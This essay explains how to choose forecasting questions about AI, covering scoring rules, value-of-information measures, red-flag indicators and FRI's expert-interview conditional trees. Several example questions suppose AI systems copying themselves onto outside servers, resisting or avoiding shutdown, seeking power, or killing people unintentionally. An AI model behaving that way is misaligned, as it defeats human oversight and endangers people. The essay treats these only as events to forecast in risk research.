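# Choosing questions for AI forecasting: decision relevance, resolvability and independence

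## What a question set is for, and why its three aims conflict

In judgmental forecasting, people assign probabilities to future events and later check them against what happened. They work from forecasting questions, which are questions about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. Governments, companies and charitable funders use these questions to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, how it will affect work and security, and which precautions would help. One question seldom covers what they need, so researchers assemble a question set, a group of questions that people forecast and read together. Forecasters have limited time and some questions are far more informative than others, so researchers have to choose which ones to include.

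In a forecasting tournament, many people or teams answer the same set of questions, and the organisers score them for accuracy as the questions resolve. A question's resolution is the settling of its answer, and the written rules for this are its resolution criteria. Occasionally the rules do not fit what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose data never appeared because a US government shutdown had halted their collection. Organisers annul such a question, which means they cancel it without scoring anyone.

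The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a real AI example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports monthly forecasts from 339 experts, gathered by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. If the question resolves yes, the outcome is coded 1 and the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it resolves no, the score is 0.6² = 0.36. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 on a yes and 0.81 on a no, and a shrug of 50% would score 0.25 either way. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for yes and for no, which doubles every figure.)

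The example also shows how much the resolution rules matter. The question can resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2040. The rules also need to define "substantially help". Tying resolution to the award of the prize would add at least two years, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits that long after publication before awarding it.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 60% but considers announcing 90% to look decisive. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse because lower is better. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) said the point of the rule is that people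 who shade their probabilities for show, or out of emotion, get worse scores.

### Relevance, resolvability and independence

Designers want every question set to have three properties, any two of which can conflict. Decision relevance is how much an answer or forecast could change what a decision-maker does. Resolvability is how surely, clearly and soon people can settle a question. Independence is how little one question's outcome helps you predict another's.

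"Will humans lose control of advanced AI by 2040?" is highly relevant to a government that can influence AI development. But there is no agreed test for loss of control, and if it happened gradually, there might be no clear date when it occurred. A designer could ask instead whether an AI company will report, by the end of 2027, that a model copied itself onto an outside server. That question would resolve on time, but the government would learn about only one kind of incident, and only at companies willing to report it.

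Relevance and independence also conflict, because questions relevant to the same decision can depend on the same trend. Suppose the same government wants to know whether to prepare for very rapid progress, and starts with "Will an AI system do a month of a software engineer's work unaided by the end of 2028?" Similar questions about mathematicians, biologists and AI researchers look just as useful, because each tracks the general pace of AI progress. But two years of fast progress would resolve all four to yes, so the government would learn little more from four answers than from one.

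Resolvability and independence conflict because the questions that are easiest to resolve tend to draw on the same data. "Will the top score on a given coding test exceed 90% on 31 March 2027?" takes a minute to write and a minute to check. So do the versions for 80% and 85%, and for April, May and June, but one strong model release could decide them all. Bosse and colleagues complain that earlier automated question sets drew on recurring sources, such as economic indicators and sports statistics, and so produced highly correlated or rather trivial questions. Varied questions take more work because each needs its own rules and source.

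Software is reducing that labour. The same team used AI agents that search the web to generate 1,499 questions on subjects from court cases to hurricanes. From a hand-checked sample of 100, they estimated that about 4% needed annulling, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site. Reducing the labour weakens this last conflict but does not remove the other two, which come from the subject itself.

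### The tournaments of the 2010s

Organisers first ran into the problem in geopolitics. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a tournament between five research programmes. Over four years it collected more than a million forecasts on 500 questions, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The questions included whether the euro would fall below $1.20 in the next year and whether Tunisia's president would flee into exile within six months. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and introduced the word "superforecaster" for generalists with top accuracy records.

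The questions suited IARPA's goal, which was to find out which programme could produce the most accurate probabilities. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that IARPA judged the programmes on cumulative Brier scores. This required many questions that would close during the contest and have indisputable answers. Nobody needed the answers to combine into a larger picture. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls a "miscellaneous, hodgepodge of questions" that included the Syrian civil war and Spanish bond yields.

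Critics called the tournaments games of trivial pursuits, and Tetlock partly agreed. In the 2015 class he repeated their comparison with a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is there. Researchers had good ways to measure accuracy but hardly any to measure the quality of questions. He described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what you meant. Policymakers cared about the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, which were too vague to use as tournament questions. Organisers could ask about bond yields instead, but the answers would reveal little about the eurozone.

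Tetlock's remedy was the question cluster, a group of small resolvable questions that each bear a little on a big one. For "Will China become more aggressive?" his list included clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might have its own local cause, and that several of them might still not add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that they might not, and claimed only that they shift the probabilities in one direction.

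An early cluster of AI questions supports her objection. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* listed possible signs of an AI-driven "fourth industrial revolution", including the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the automation of half of all accounting jobs by 2020. AlphaGo won, and most accountants kept their jobs. Both questions resolved clearly, but readers still had to decide how much weight to give each result as a sign of the revolution.

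### The case for a portfolio

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) examine the trade-off where it is hardest, for events that could end or cripple humanity. The questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Questions about early signs resolve quickly, but people can dispute what those signs mean. They call for a portfolio of questions "with offsetting strengths and weaknesses" rather than one ideal kind. Some would resolve rigorously but be of doubtful relevance, and others would be plainly relevant but hard to resolve. Resolving the quick questions shows whether forecasters are any good and which way events are moving, while the slow questions keep attention on the outcome people fear.

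They wanted clusters of early-warning indicators, which are nearer and more easily settled questions used as evidence about the distant one. Each indicator should correlate highly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other indicators. For questions that resolve slowly, they proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

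Two indicators that each correlate very strongly with an outcome must also correlate with each other. If each has a correlation of r with the outcome, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when r is 0.9 and about zero when r is 0.7. A designer who wants uncorrelated indicators therefore has to accept weaker ones.

Karger and colleagues also sketched how the usefulness of a forecast changes with its horizon. They multiply accuracy by d^√T for a forecast T years out, where d is a number below 1. The value of early warning grows with T, as log √(1 + T) + 0.1. The product of the two peaks at 5 to 10 years when d is 0.75, and at 20 to 40 years when d is 0.9 and accuracy decays more slowly. These constants are their best guesses, and changing them can move the peak considerably. With d at 0.5, it falls at about two years. They acknowledge that no one yet knows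 how fast the link between early signs and distant outcomes fades. That uncertainty is a reason to spread questions over several horizons, but it is not enough to determine how many to include at each.

### Three purposes, three orders of priority

A question set may be meant to inform a decision, to find out which forecasters are best, or to test rival views of AI against each other. Its purpose determines how to balance decision relevance, resolvability and independence when they conflict.

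| Purpose | Matters most | Next | Gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing a decision | Relevance | Independence | Resolvability |
| Ranking forecasters | Resolvability | Independence | Relevance |
| Testing rival views | Resolvability | Relevance, to the dispute | Independence |

An official choosing safeguards this year will act on the forecast long before anyone knows the answer. FRI's chief executive reports in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that conditional policy forecasts often help decision-makers most, such as forecasts of how far various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. No observation can fully settle such a forecast, because it compares a world with the safeguard to a world without it, and only one of them will happen. The wording must still be clear enough that everyone estimates the same thing. After relevance, independence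 matters most here, because the official has little time and may mistake five versions of one question for five pieces of evidence.

The executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, goes further in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. A former UK Treasury adviser, he accuses forecasters of a "fetish for resolution criteria" and says they give precise answers to questions that officials never asked. In his experience, the benefit comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart, which doesn't require the question to resolve. This is one practitioner's testimony, without measurements, but it fits how forecasts enter decisions and explains why a question set built for scoring may not interest a minister.

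Ranking forecasters requires quite a different set. Its questions must resolve, because an unresolved question gives no score, and there must be many of them, because a ranking based on a handful mostly reflects luck. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and compare a forecaster who always says 70% with one who always says 60%. The better forecaster leads by only 0.01 per question on average, while the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Roughly 340 independent questions are needed for the average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common bar for ruling out luck. If the questions all came out the same way, the worse forecaster would finish ahead 30% of the time, however many there were. Real gaps can be about as small as the 0.01 in this example. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and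 OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as secondary, since it depends on who is deciding.

Relevance still matters when the aim is to rank forecasters, because skill in one subject may not carry over to another. A former top forecaster on the prediction site Manifold says in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that there is no evidence that trivial markets help to identify good forecasters. FRI's chief executive, who defends the field, says in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that superforecasters and typical experts have often underestimated progress in AI capabilities. A designer who wants to know whom to trust about AI should therefore ask questions about AI, even if no single question bears on a decision.

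In a test of rival views, the losing side has a strong incentive to dispute the result. The standard defences, according to Tetlock and colleagues, are that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Resolution rules that both camps accept in advance rule out these defences, so resolvability comes first here too. Tetlock suggested that each camp write ten or twenty questions it expects to answer better than its opponents. A camp wins clearly if it does better on the other side's questions as well as its own.

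Relevance then means relevance to the dispute. If one camp gives an event an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, a yes multiplies the odds in favour of the first camp's view by four. If both give it 80%, the answer doesn't change those odds, though it may matter a great deal to a minister. FRI learned this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* recounts that forecasters there expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) within a few years, and that people's disagreement about AI's impact was not about progress on those benchmarks. Some dependence between questions is unavoidable in such a test, because a view of AI consists of linked predictions. The scorer therefore has to avoid counting one surprise as several independent pieces of evidence.

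The same question can sometimes help settle a dispute and inform a decision. FRI staff argue in *Introducing LEAP* that questions central to a disagreement between rival views have a high value of information, meaning that learning the answer should change beliefs or improve decisions a good deal. That holds when the decision depends on the dispute, as it might for a government deciding whether to plan for rapid automation. But a company choosing between two safeguards this quarter may need a number on which both camps already agree.

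## Measuring how much an answer would be worth

Suppose a national health service is deciding whether to buy a backup system against cyberattacks run by AI agents. It particularly fears an attack that shuts down its hospital network for a week in 2028 (event U). U is its target outcome, the event it wants other questions to help it predict. Its analysts put the probability of U at 10%. They can't wait for U to resolve, because a backup bought after the attack would be useless, so they choose an indicator that resolves sooner. This indicator, C, is that an AI-run attack shuts down another country's hospital network by the middle of 2027.

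To value C, the analysts need three more probabilities. They think C is 20% likely. If C happens, they would raise their forecast of U to 30%, which is written P(U|C), the probability of U given C. If it doesn't, they would lower the forecast to 5%, which is P(U|not C). Today's forecast, P(U), must equal the average of these two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. P(U|not C) therefore follows from P(U), P(C) and P(U|C).

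### How far an answer would move a belief

In statistics and economics, value of information (VOI) usually means what information is worth to someone making a decision. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, describes it as a "decision-theoretic framework". FRI uses the same name for how much an answer is expected to change a belief. The two quantities can differ so much that they need separate names, decision VOI and belief VOI.

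The average change in P(U) can't measure belief VOI because it is always zero. For example, C has a 20% chance of raising the forecast by 20 points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 5, so the changes cancel. Averaging the squared changes avoids this and gives C a belief VOI of 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01.

That figure is also the expected improvement in the analysts' Brier score on U. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the variance of U. Once C resolves, the expected score is 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08. Learning C therefore removes 0.01, or about 11% of the variance.

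A rarer and more alarming indicator, D, is that AI-run attacks shut down hospital networks in five countries within a week. The analysts give D a 1% chance. A yes would raise their forecast of U by 50 points, to 60%, compared with 20 points for a yes on C. A no would lower it only to about 9.5%. D removes just 0.0025 of the variance, under 3% of the total, because it will almost certainly resolve no and barely change the forecast.

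FRI measures the change differently. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new forecast p from an old forecast q is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Belief VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

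VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.154 if the answer to C is yes and 0.017 if it is no, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044. This is the expected improvement in the analysts' log score, another accuracy score, equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

On its own, 0.044 is hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest VOI that any question could have for the same person. That maximum belongs to a question whose answer reveals U itself, and it equals the entropy of U:

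maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)).

At P(U) = 10% the maximum is 0.325, so C captures 13.6% of it, compared with 11% under the variance measure, and D captures 2.4%, compared with 2.8%. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect these percentages.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the percentage as the share of uncertainty that an answer resolves in expectation. One particular answer can still increase uncertainty, because only the average uncertainty over both answers has to fall. If C happens, for example, the analysts move from 10% to a less confident 30%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

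The two measures differ most when U is very unlikely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. The smaller move ranks higher only after the KL divergence is divided by the maximum, which gives 4.9% for the smaller move and 0.8% for the larger. Without that division, the KL divergence is about nine times larger for the move from 15%, and the squared change is 900 times larger. A designer who prefers FRI's percentage is therefore choosing to treat a doubling of a tiny risk as a large change.

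Rosenberg and colleagues also give a sense of what counts as a good score. In 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to find questions that would change their minds by 2030. The target outcome was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median score for each participant's best question was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. At 13.6%, the health service's indicator would be unusually good.

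### Why a large update can be worth nothing

None of these figures depends on what the health service can do. Suppose U would cost the service £100 million, and the backup would prevent the whole loss for £20 million. Without further information, the expected loss is 10% of £100 million, or £10 million. The backup costs more than that, so the service should not buy it.

If the service can wait for the answer to C, it has a better plan. After a yes, the expected loss is £30 million, so it buys the backup for £20 million. After a no, the expected loss is £5 million, so it doesn't buy it. The expected cost of this plan is 0.2 × £20 million + 0.8 × £5 million = £8 million. Learning C is therefore worth £2 million.

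If the backup costs £40 million, C is worth nothing. Even after a yes, the expected loss is only £30 million, so the service would not buy the backup whatever the answer. The analysts' beliefs change as much as before, but the decision stays the same. C is also worth nothing if the backup costs less than £5 million, because the backup is then worth buying after either answer. C is worth the most, £4 million, when the backup costs £10 million, the price at which the service is undecided before learning the answer.

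With the expensive backup, D becomes the better indicator. After a yes on D, the expected loss is £60 million, so buying the £40 million backup saves £20 million. The chance of a yes is 1%, which makes D worth £0.2 million.

| | Indicator C | Indicator D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 20% | 1% |
| P(U) after a yes | 30% | 60% |
| P(U) after a no | 5% | 9.5% |
| Share of variance removed | 11% | 2.8% |
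| FRI's percentage of maximum | 13.6% | 2.4% |
| Decision VOI, backup costs £20 million | £2 million | £0.4 million |
| Decision VOI, backup costs £40 million | £0 | £0.2 million |

Rosenberg and colleagues call events like D "red flags" and list them separately from the questions with high VOI. The table gives a reason to keep a few of them in a question set for decision-makers, particularly where the available precautions are expensive and only a large update would justify them.

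The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. If the supplier needs a year to install the backup, an answer in mid-2027 comes too late to protect the network in early 2028, and C loses much of its value. A forecast of C could still help. The £20 million backup becomes worth buying when P(U) reaches 20%, which requires P(C) to reach 60%. If good forecasters persuaded the service that C was 70% likely, it should order the backup at once, but if they only raised its estimate from 20% to 40%, it should carry on as before. A designer can work out such thresholds before asking anyone to forecast, and drop questions for which no plausible forecast would cross one.

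### Putting a price on a whole platform

Nobody has listed the options and costs that readers of most forecasting platforms face. In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (2021), a post on his blog Measure is unceasing, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to value questions without that information. He scored a random sample of 200 questions on three scales: how directly each might change a decision (0 to 4), how well it suited forecasters rather than, say, financial markets (1 to 4), and how wide its scope was, from a detail of one organisation (0.5) through provincial and national matters to global ones (5). He then multiplied the scores, so a question that would change no decision was worth zero.

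Ten questions scored the maximum of 80. Sempere assumed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each were worth $2,000 a year, or $20,000 together. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with enough forecasts to count, about nine times as many as his sample, so he scaled this up to roughly $182,000. He also assumed that the best questions supplied 80% of the total value, which gave an estimate of about $225,000 a year for the platform.

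The result depends directly on the $2,000 figure, for which he offers no evidence. If the true figure were $200, the platform would be worth $22,500. A single price per question is also hard to defend, because in the health service example the answer to C is worth £2 million to a service with a £20 million backup and nothing to one whose backup costs twice as much. Sempere himself has doubts about multiplying the scores, because a question with 3 for relevance and 1 for scope gets the same total as one with 1 and 3, and he suspects that the more relevant question is worth more.

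Sempere also tends to dismiss questions about events too large for readers to influence, such as whether Israel will recognise Palestine by 2070. That seems too strict. The health service can't influence the attackers either, but C is valuable to it because the service can limit the damage. Sempere grants in a footnote that people considering emigration might use such forecasts, but doubts that many read Metaculus.

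His scales are better for filtering questions than for estimating how much an answer would be worth. Scoring 200 questions takes one person a modest amount of time and reveals questions that nobody would act on. He found many, including one about the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The zero for relevance accounts for most of this filtering, and a designer could apply it without the rest of the arithmetic.

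### Agreement and disagreement between forecasters

Belief VOI describes one person at a time. Designers usually have a group of forecasters, who may read the same answer differently.

Karger and colleagues propose an Evidence Ratio that takes this into account. Each forecaster gives P(U|C) and P(U|not C). The ratio is the gap between the two group averages, divided by the typical spread of opinion:

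Evidence Ratio = |mean P(U|C) − mean P(U|not C)| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three forecasters put P(U|C) at 28%, 30% and 32%, and P(U|not C) at 4%, 5% and 6%. The averages are 25 points apart and the standard deviations are 2 points and 1 point, so the ratio is about 17. If the forecasters had instead said 10%, 30% and 50%, and then 1%, 5% and 9%, the averages would be the same but the ratio would fall to about 2.

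Karger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a forecast of explosive economic growth by 2045. Forecasters might put the chance at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. Learning whether the Boston Red Sox won the 2030 World Series would leave the forecast at 15% either way, so the ratio for that question would be zero.

A high ratio is useful to an official who has to explain a warning to colleagues, because the forecasters agree on what the warning means. Karger and colleagues expect policymakers to change their views faster when they see forecasts on such questions, and suggest testing this in randomised trials. But agreement can also come from a shared mistake. The spread in the formula also reflects how far apart the forecasters started, as well as how differently they would update. If one person starts at 20% and another at 0.1%, a question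 whose answer doubled both forecasts would get a low ratio even though both people reacted the same way.

The formula also leaves out P(C), the probability of the indicator. The gap is about 50 points for D and 25 for C, so with equal spreads D's ratio would be twice C's, even though C removes four times as much variance. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this probability matters. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be strong evidence of coming nuclear extinction but is extremely unlikely, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are weaker evidence but much more likely. They recommend the ratio mainly for comparing indicators of the same outcome. Even then, designers should set a minimum probability or report belief VOI alongside the ratio.

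When a question is meant to settle a dispute, its designer needs to know how much the answer would bring two people closer to agreement. FRI measures this with the value of discrimination (VOD), which is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after question C resolves. To calculate disagreement, FRI takes the gain in log score each person would get by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and adds the two gains.

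Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob, who gives it a 1% chance. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, a disagreement of 1.28 using logarithms to base 10. If AGI arrived, Bob would move to 60% and they would agree completely. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60%, Bob would drop to 0.4%, and the disagreement would grow to about 1.5. FRI combines their AGI forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a 50% chance here, so the expected disagreement is roughly 0.77. The VOD is the reduction from 1.28, about 0.5, or 40% of the original disagreement.

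Neither Alice nor Bob believes the compromise probability of 50%. Alice's forecast implies that they will almost certainly end up agreeing, while Bob's implies that they will almost certainly end up further apart than they started. When the two sides disagree this sharply about C, a designer should show both calculations, because a single average hides them.

Real disputes about AI have proved harder to narrow. The best question in the 2023 project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

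VOD can also be zero for a question on which the two sides disagree. The median worried participant thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. Yet the median person in each group said the answer would not change their forecast of catastrophe at all, so they did not expect it to affect their disagreement about risk. The answer would still help an onlooker compare the two groups' foresight.

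### Can people predict their own updates?

All these measures, apart from Sempere's scores, rely on people guessing what they would believe after learning something they don't yet know. Experiments suggest that people do this badly. In three experiments, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (*Updating*, 2012) compared the probability people gave to an event while supposing that something else was true with the probability they gave after learning that it was true. Supposing appeared to change their estimates less. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) likewise found that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones.

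If forecasters on AI behave the same way, the updates they state are too small, and so are the VOIs calculated from them. Suppose the health service's analysts say they would move to 30% after a yes on C but would actually move to 45%. To stay consistent, they would have to drop to 1.25% after a no. C would then remove 34% of the variance instead of 11%, and with the £40 million backup it would be worth £1 million instead of nothing.

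A ranking by belief VOI is more robust than the figures themselves. If people understate all their updates in the same proportion, the variance measure shrinks by the same factor for every question and the order doesn't change. A ranking by decision VOI can change, because even a modest error can put a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold for action. The error also may not be uniform. Aina and colleagues found that people struggled more when signals were asymmetric, and the signal from an indicator like D, with one dramatic answer and one dull one, may well be asymmetric.

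Forecasters also make errors through haste and poor arithmetic. For most questions in the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to spend about ten minutes on their forecasts. They asked for P(C) and P(U|C), then calculated P(U|not C) from these and P(U). This saves time, but any mistake in those answers carries over into the calculated one. Someone who says that U is 10% likely, C is 20% likely and U would be 60% likely after C has implied a probability of −2.5% for U without C. Asking for both conditional forecasts would reveal the inconsistency and let the forecaster correct it.

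With 11 people in each group, chance also affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated random samples from their participants to see how often the order would change. In the worried group, a question about explosive economic growth by 2070 ranked above almost every other question in every sample. The sceptics' top question, on whether superforecasters would become more worried, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, and the order of many lower questions was mostly due to chance. A designer could reasonably use such results to separate a strong group of questions from a weak one, but not to choose the sixth question over the seventh.

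People may also picture different things when they suppose that C has happened. If C is an AI system resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a model defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that barely meets the resolution rules. The real event will have details that neither of them imagined. It helps to word the question more precisely and to ask forecasters to describe the event they have in mind.

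The 2023 project gives weak evidence that people's actual updates can differ greatly from their stated ones. The median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem by 2030, and at about 21% if they didn't, so greater public concern went with slightly higher risk. But during the two months of the project, one worried participant made their largest update in the opposite direction, halving their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. This is one person, and the events were not the same, since something may already have gone badly wrong by the time 15% of Americans put AI first.

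The best reply to the objection is that designers cannot avoid such guesses. Someone who picks questions by instinct is also guessing which answers will change people's minds, but without writing the guess down or checking that it is consistent. Written estimates can surprise the people choosing the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues had expected near-term economic growth to matter, but the median participant in both groups gave no weight to whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. McCaslin and colleagues report that questions drawn from expert interviews scored much higher on average than popular questions from forecasting platforms. Instinct alone could not have supplied that comparison, though it rests on the same kind of stated updates.

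Written estimates also make it possible to check later who was right. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to forecasters as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they said they would. A designer can learn sooner whether a group of forecasters tends to understate its updates, and by how much, by including a few indicators that resolve within months and recording P(U) before and after each one resolves. Until then, it makes sense to recalculate each decision VOI with updates 50% larger than stated, and to keep any question that becomes valuable under that assumption. A designer can't simply add up the values of several indicators, because two of them may carry much the same information.

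## Finding intermediate questions by interviewing experts

A designer can only measure the value of indicators that someone has thought of. To find better ones, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts and drew a conditional tree with each of them. The tree starts from the expert's forecast of a target outcome, branches on whether certain indicators happen first, and gives a revised forecast for each branch. The researchers tried the method at FRI between May 2022 and October 2023, with human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the target outcome. Their report includes a script and a timetable so other teams can repeat the procedure.

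### Running an interview

The first step is to define the target outcome. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. Experts can think about the outcome in ordinary terms, but some will ask for the definition.

The interviewer then meets each expert separately for about an hour. The interviewer spends five minutes explaining conditional trees, using an example from another field to avoid suggesting answers, and then asks for the expert's current probability of the target outcome. Calling the figure provisional helps with experts who resist giving a number, but the interviewer should still insist on a single probability that takes everything into account. An answer like "very likely if we do nothing" isn't enough, because it leaves out the chance that people will act.

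The interviewer and expert spend the next 15 to 20 minutes on the earliest date on the tree, such as 2030. The interviewer asks what could happen by then that would most raise the expert's forecast, excluding anything the expert considers less than 10% likely. After they brainstorm, the interviewer reads the ideas back, and the expert picks the best one or joins several with "and" or "or". The expert then estimates how likely this indicator is, and how likely the target outcome would be if it happened. The interviewer adds the answers to a tree on a shared screen. The interviewer and expert repeat this for one or two later dates, usually following a path on which the signs of danger grow stronger. If an expert already considers extinction very likely, the interviewer can ask for reassuring events instead.

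McCaslin and colleagues began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit experts who expected rapid progress, so they later let experts choose their own. They also regret not asking in the interviews how likely each indicator was. Experts tended to propose dramatic events with a low probability, and that probability has a large effect on an indicator's value. For someone who puts the target outcome at 10% and would move to 30% if the indicator happened, learning whether it happened removes 0.4% of the variance if the indicator is 1% likely, 5% if it is 10% likely and 19% if it is 30% likely. This is a reason to set the minimum probability for indicators above 10%.

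An indicator must also not contain the target outcome. In the health service example, "an AI-run attack shuts down our hospitals for a week in 2028 and the minister resigns" could score highly, but it would give no warning. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by a Metaculus employee about work with Rajashree Agrawal, rules out any indicator whose measurement criteria overlap with the target's.

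### From ideas to rated questions

Few experts have practice in writing resolution criteria, and their time is expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues gave that job to a separate team. The writers drafted several versions of each idea. They checked whether a question could resolve yes without the event the expert had in mind, or resolve no even if it happened. They also changed thresholds that made either answer almost certain, and considered how much work each version would require from a forecaster. The 24 interviews, with 21 experts and three superforecasters, yielded 75 questions.

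Rating all the questions properly, at 20 minutes each, would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. Instead, eight superforecasters first rated them quickly, spending about a minute on each. The team kept 11 questions for the slower round, including two drawn at random from the low-ranked half to check the quick ratings. For each question, forecasters estimated the probability that the indicator would occur and the probability of extinction if it did. The survey software prompted them to revise answers that contradicted each other.

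A separate group of 11 experts also rated the shortlist, but each saw only three or six questions, so every question had four to six ratings. Experts had been happy to give interviews but were much less keen to rate questions. For the one-minute round, the team had used five stand-ins, colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well and tried to answer as they would. This worked badly. For questions resolving by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores, and the experts rated one of the randomly drawn low-ranked questions second highest.

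The last step is to prune the list and build the tree. You can't tell from scores for single questions how a forecaster would react to several answers together, so seven superforecasters rated all 16 combinations of yes and no for four leading questions. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise about elevenfold if all four questions resolved yes and fall by about two thirds if all four resolved no. They saw a 2.8% chance that two of the questions, one about extinction-level pathogens and the other about mass deaths caused by AI, would both resolve yes, which would raise their forecast to 6.2%. This exercise is manageable with four questions, but a fifth would double the number of combinations to 32.

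### How the questions compared with popular ones

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly by how many people had forecast them. The superforecasters rated these alongside 13 interview questions, the 11 on the shortlist and two eliminated earlier. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

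Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. The table gives the five best interview questions and the three best popular ones, with scores as percentages of the maximum VOI.

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, do AI systems kill over a million people without anyone intending it, and do experts then find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk? | Interviews | 6.34% |
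| By 2030, do AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, do developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, do experts agree that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be affordable to make? | Interviews | 1.37% |
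| By mid-2027, does OpenAI announce that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| By 2030, does an AI pass the Turing test set for a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will there be an emulation of a human brain? | Platforms | 0.23% |

The top two questions describe harm that AI has already done. The superforecasters agreed most about the value of the pathogen question, which concerns only what would be possible. They could answer it without guessing whether anyone would want to use such a weapon.

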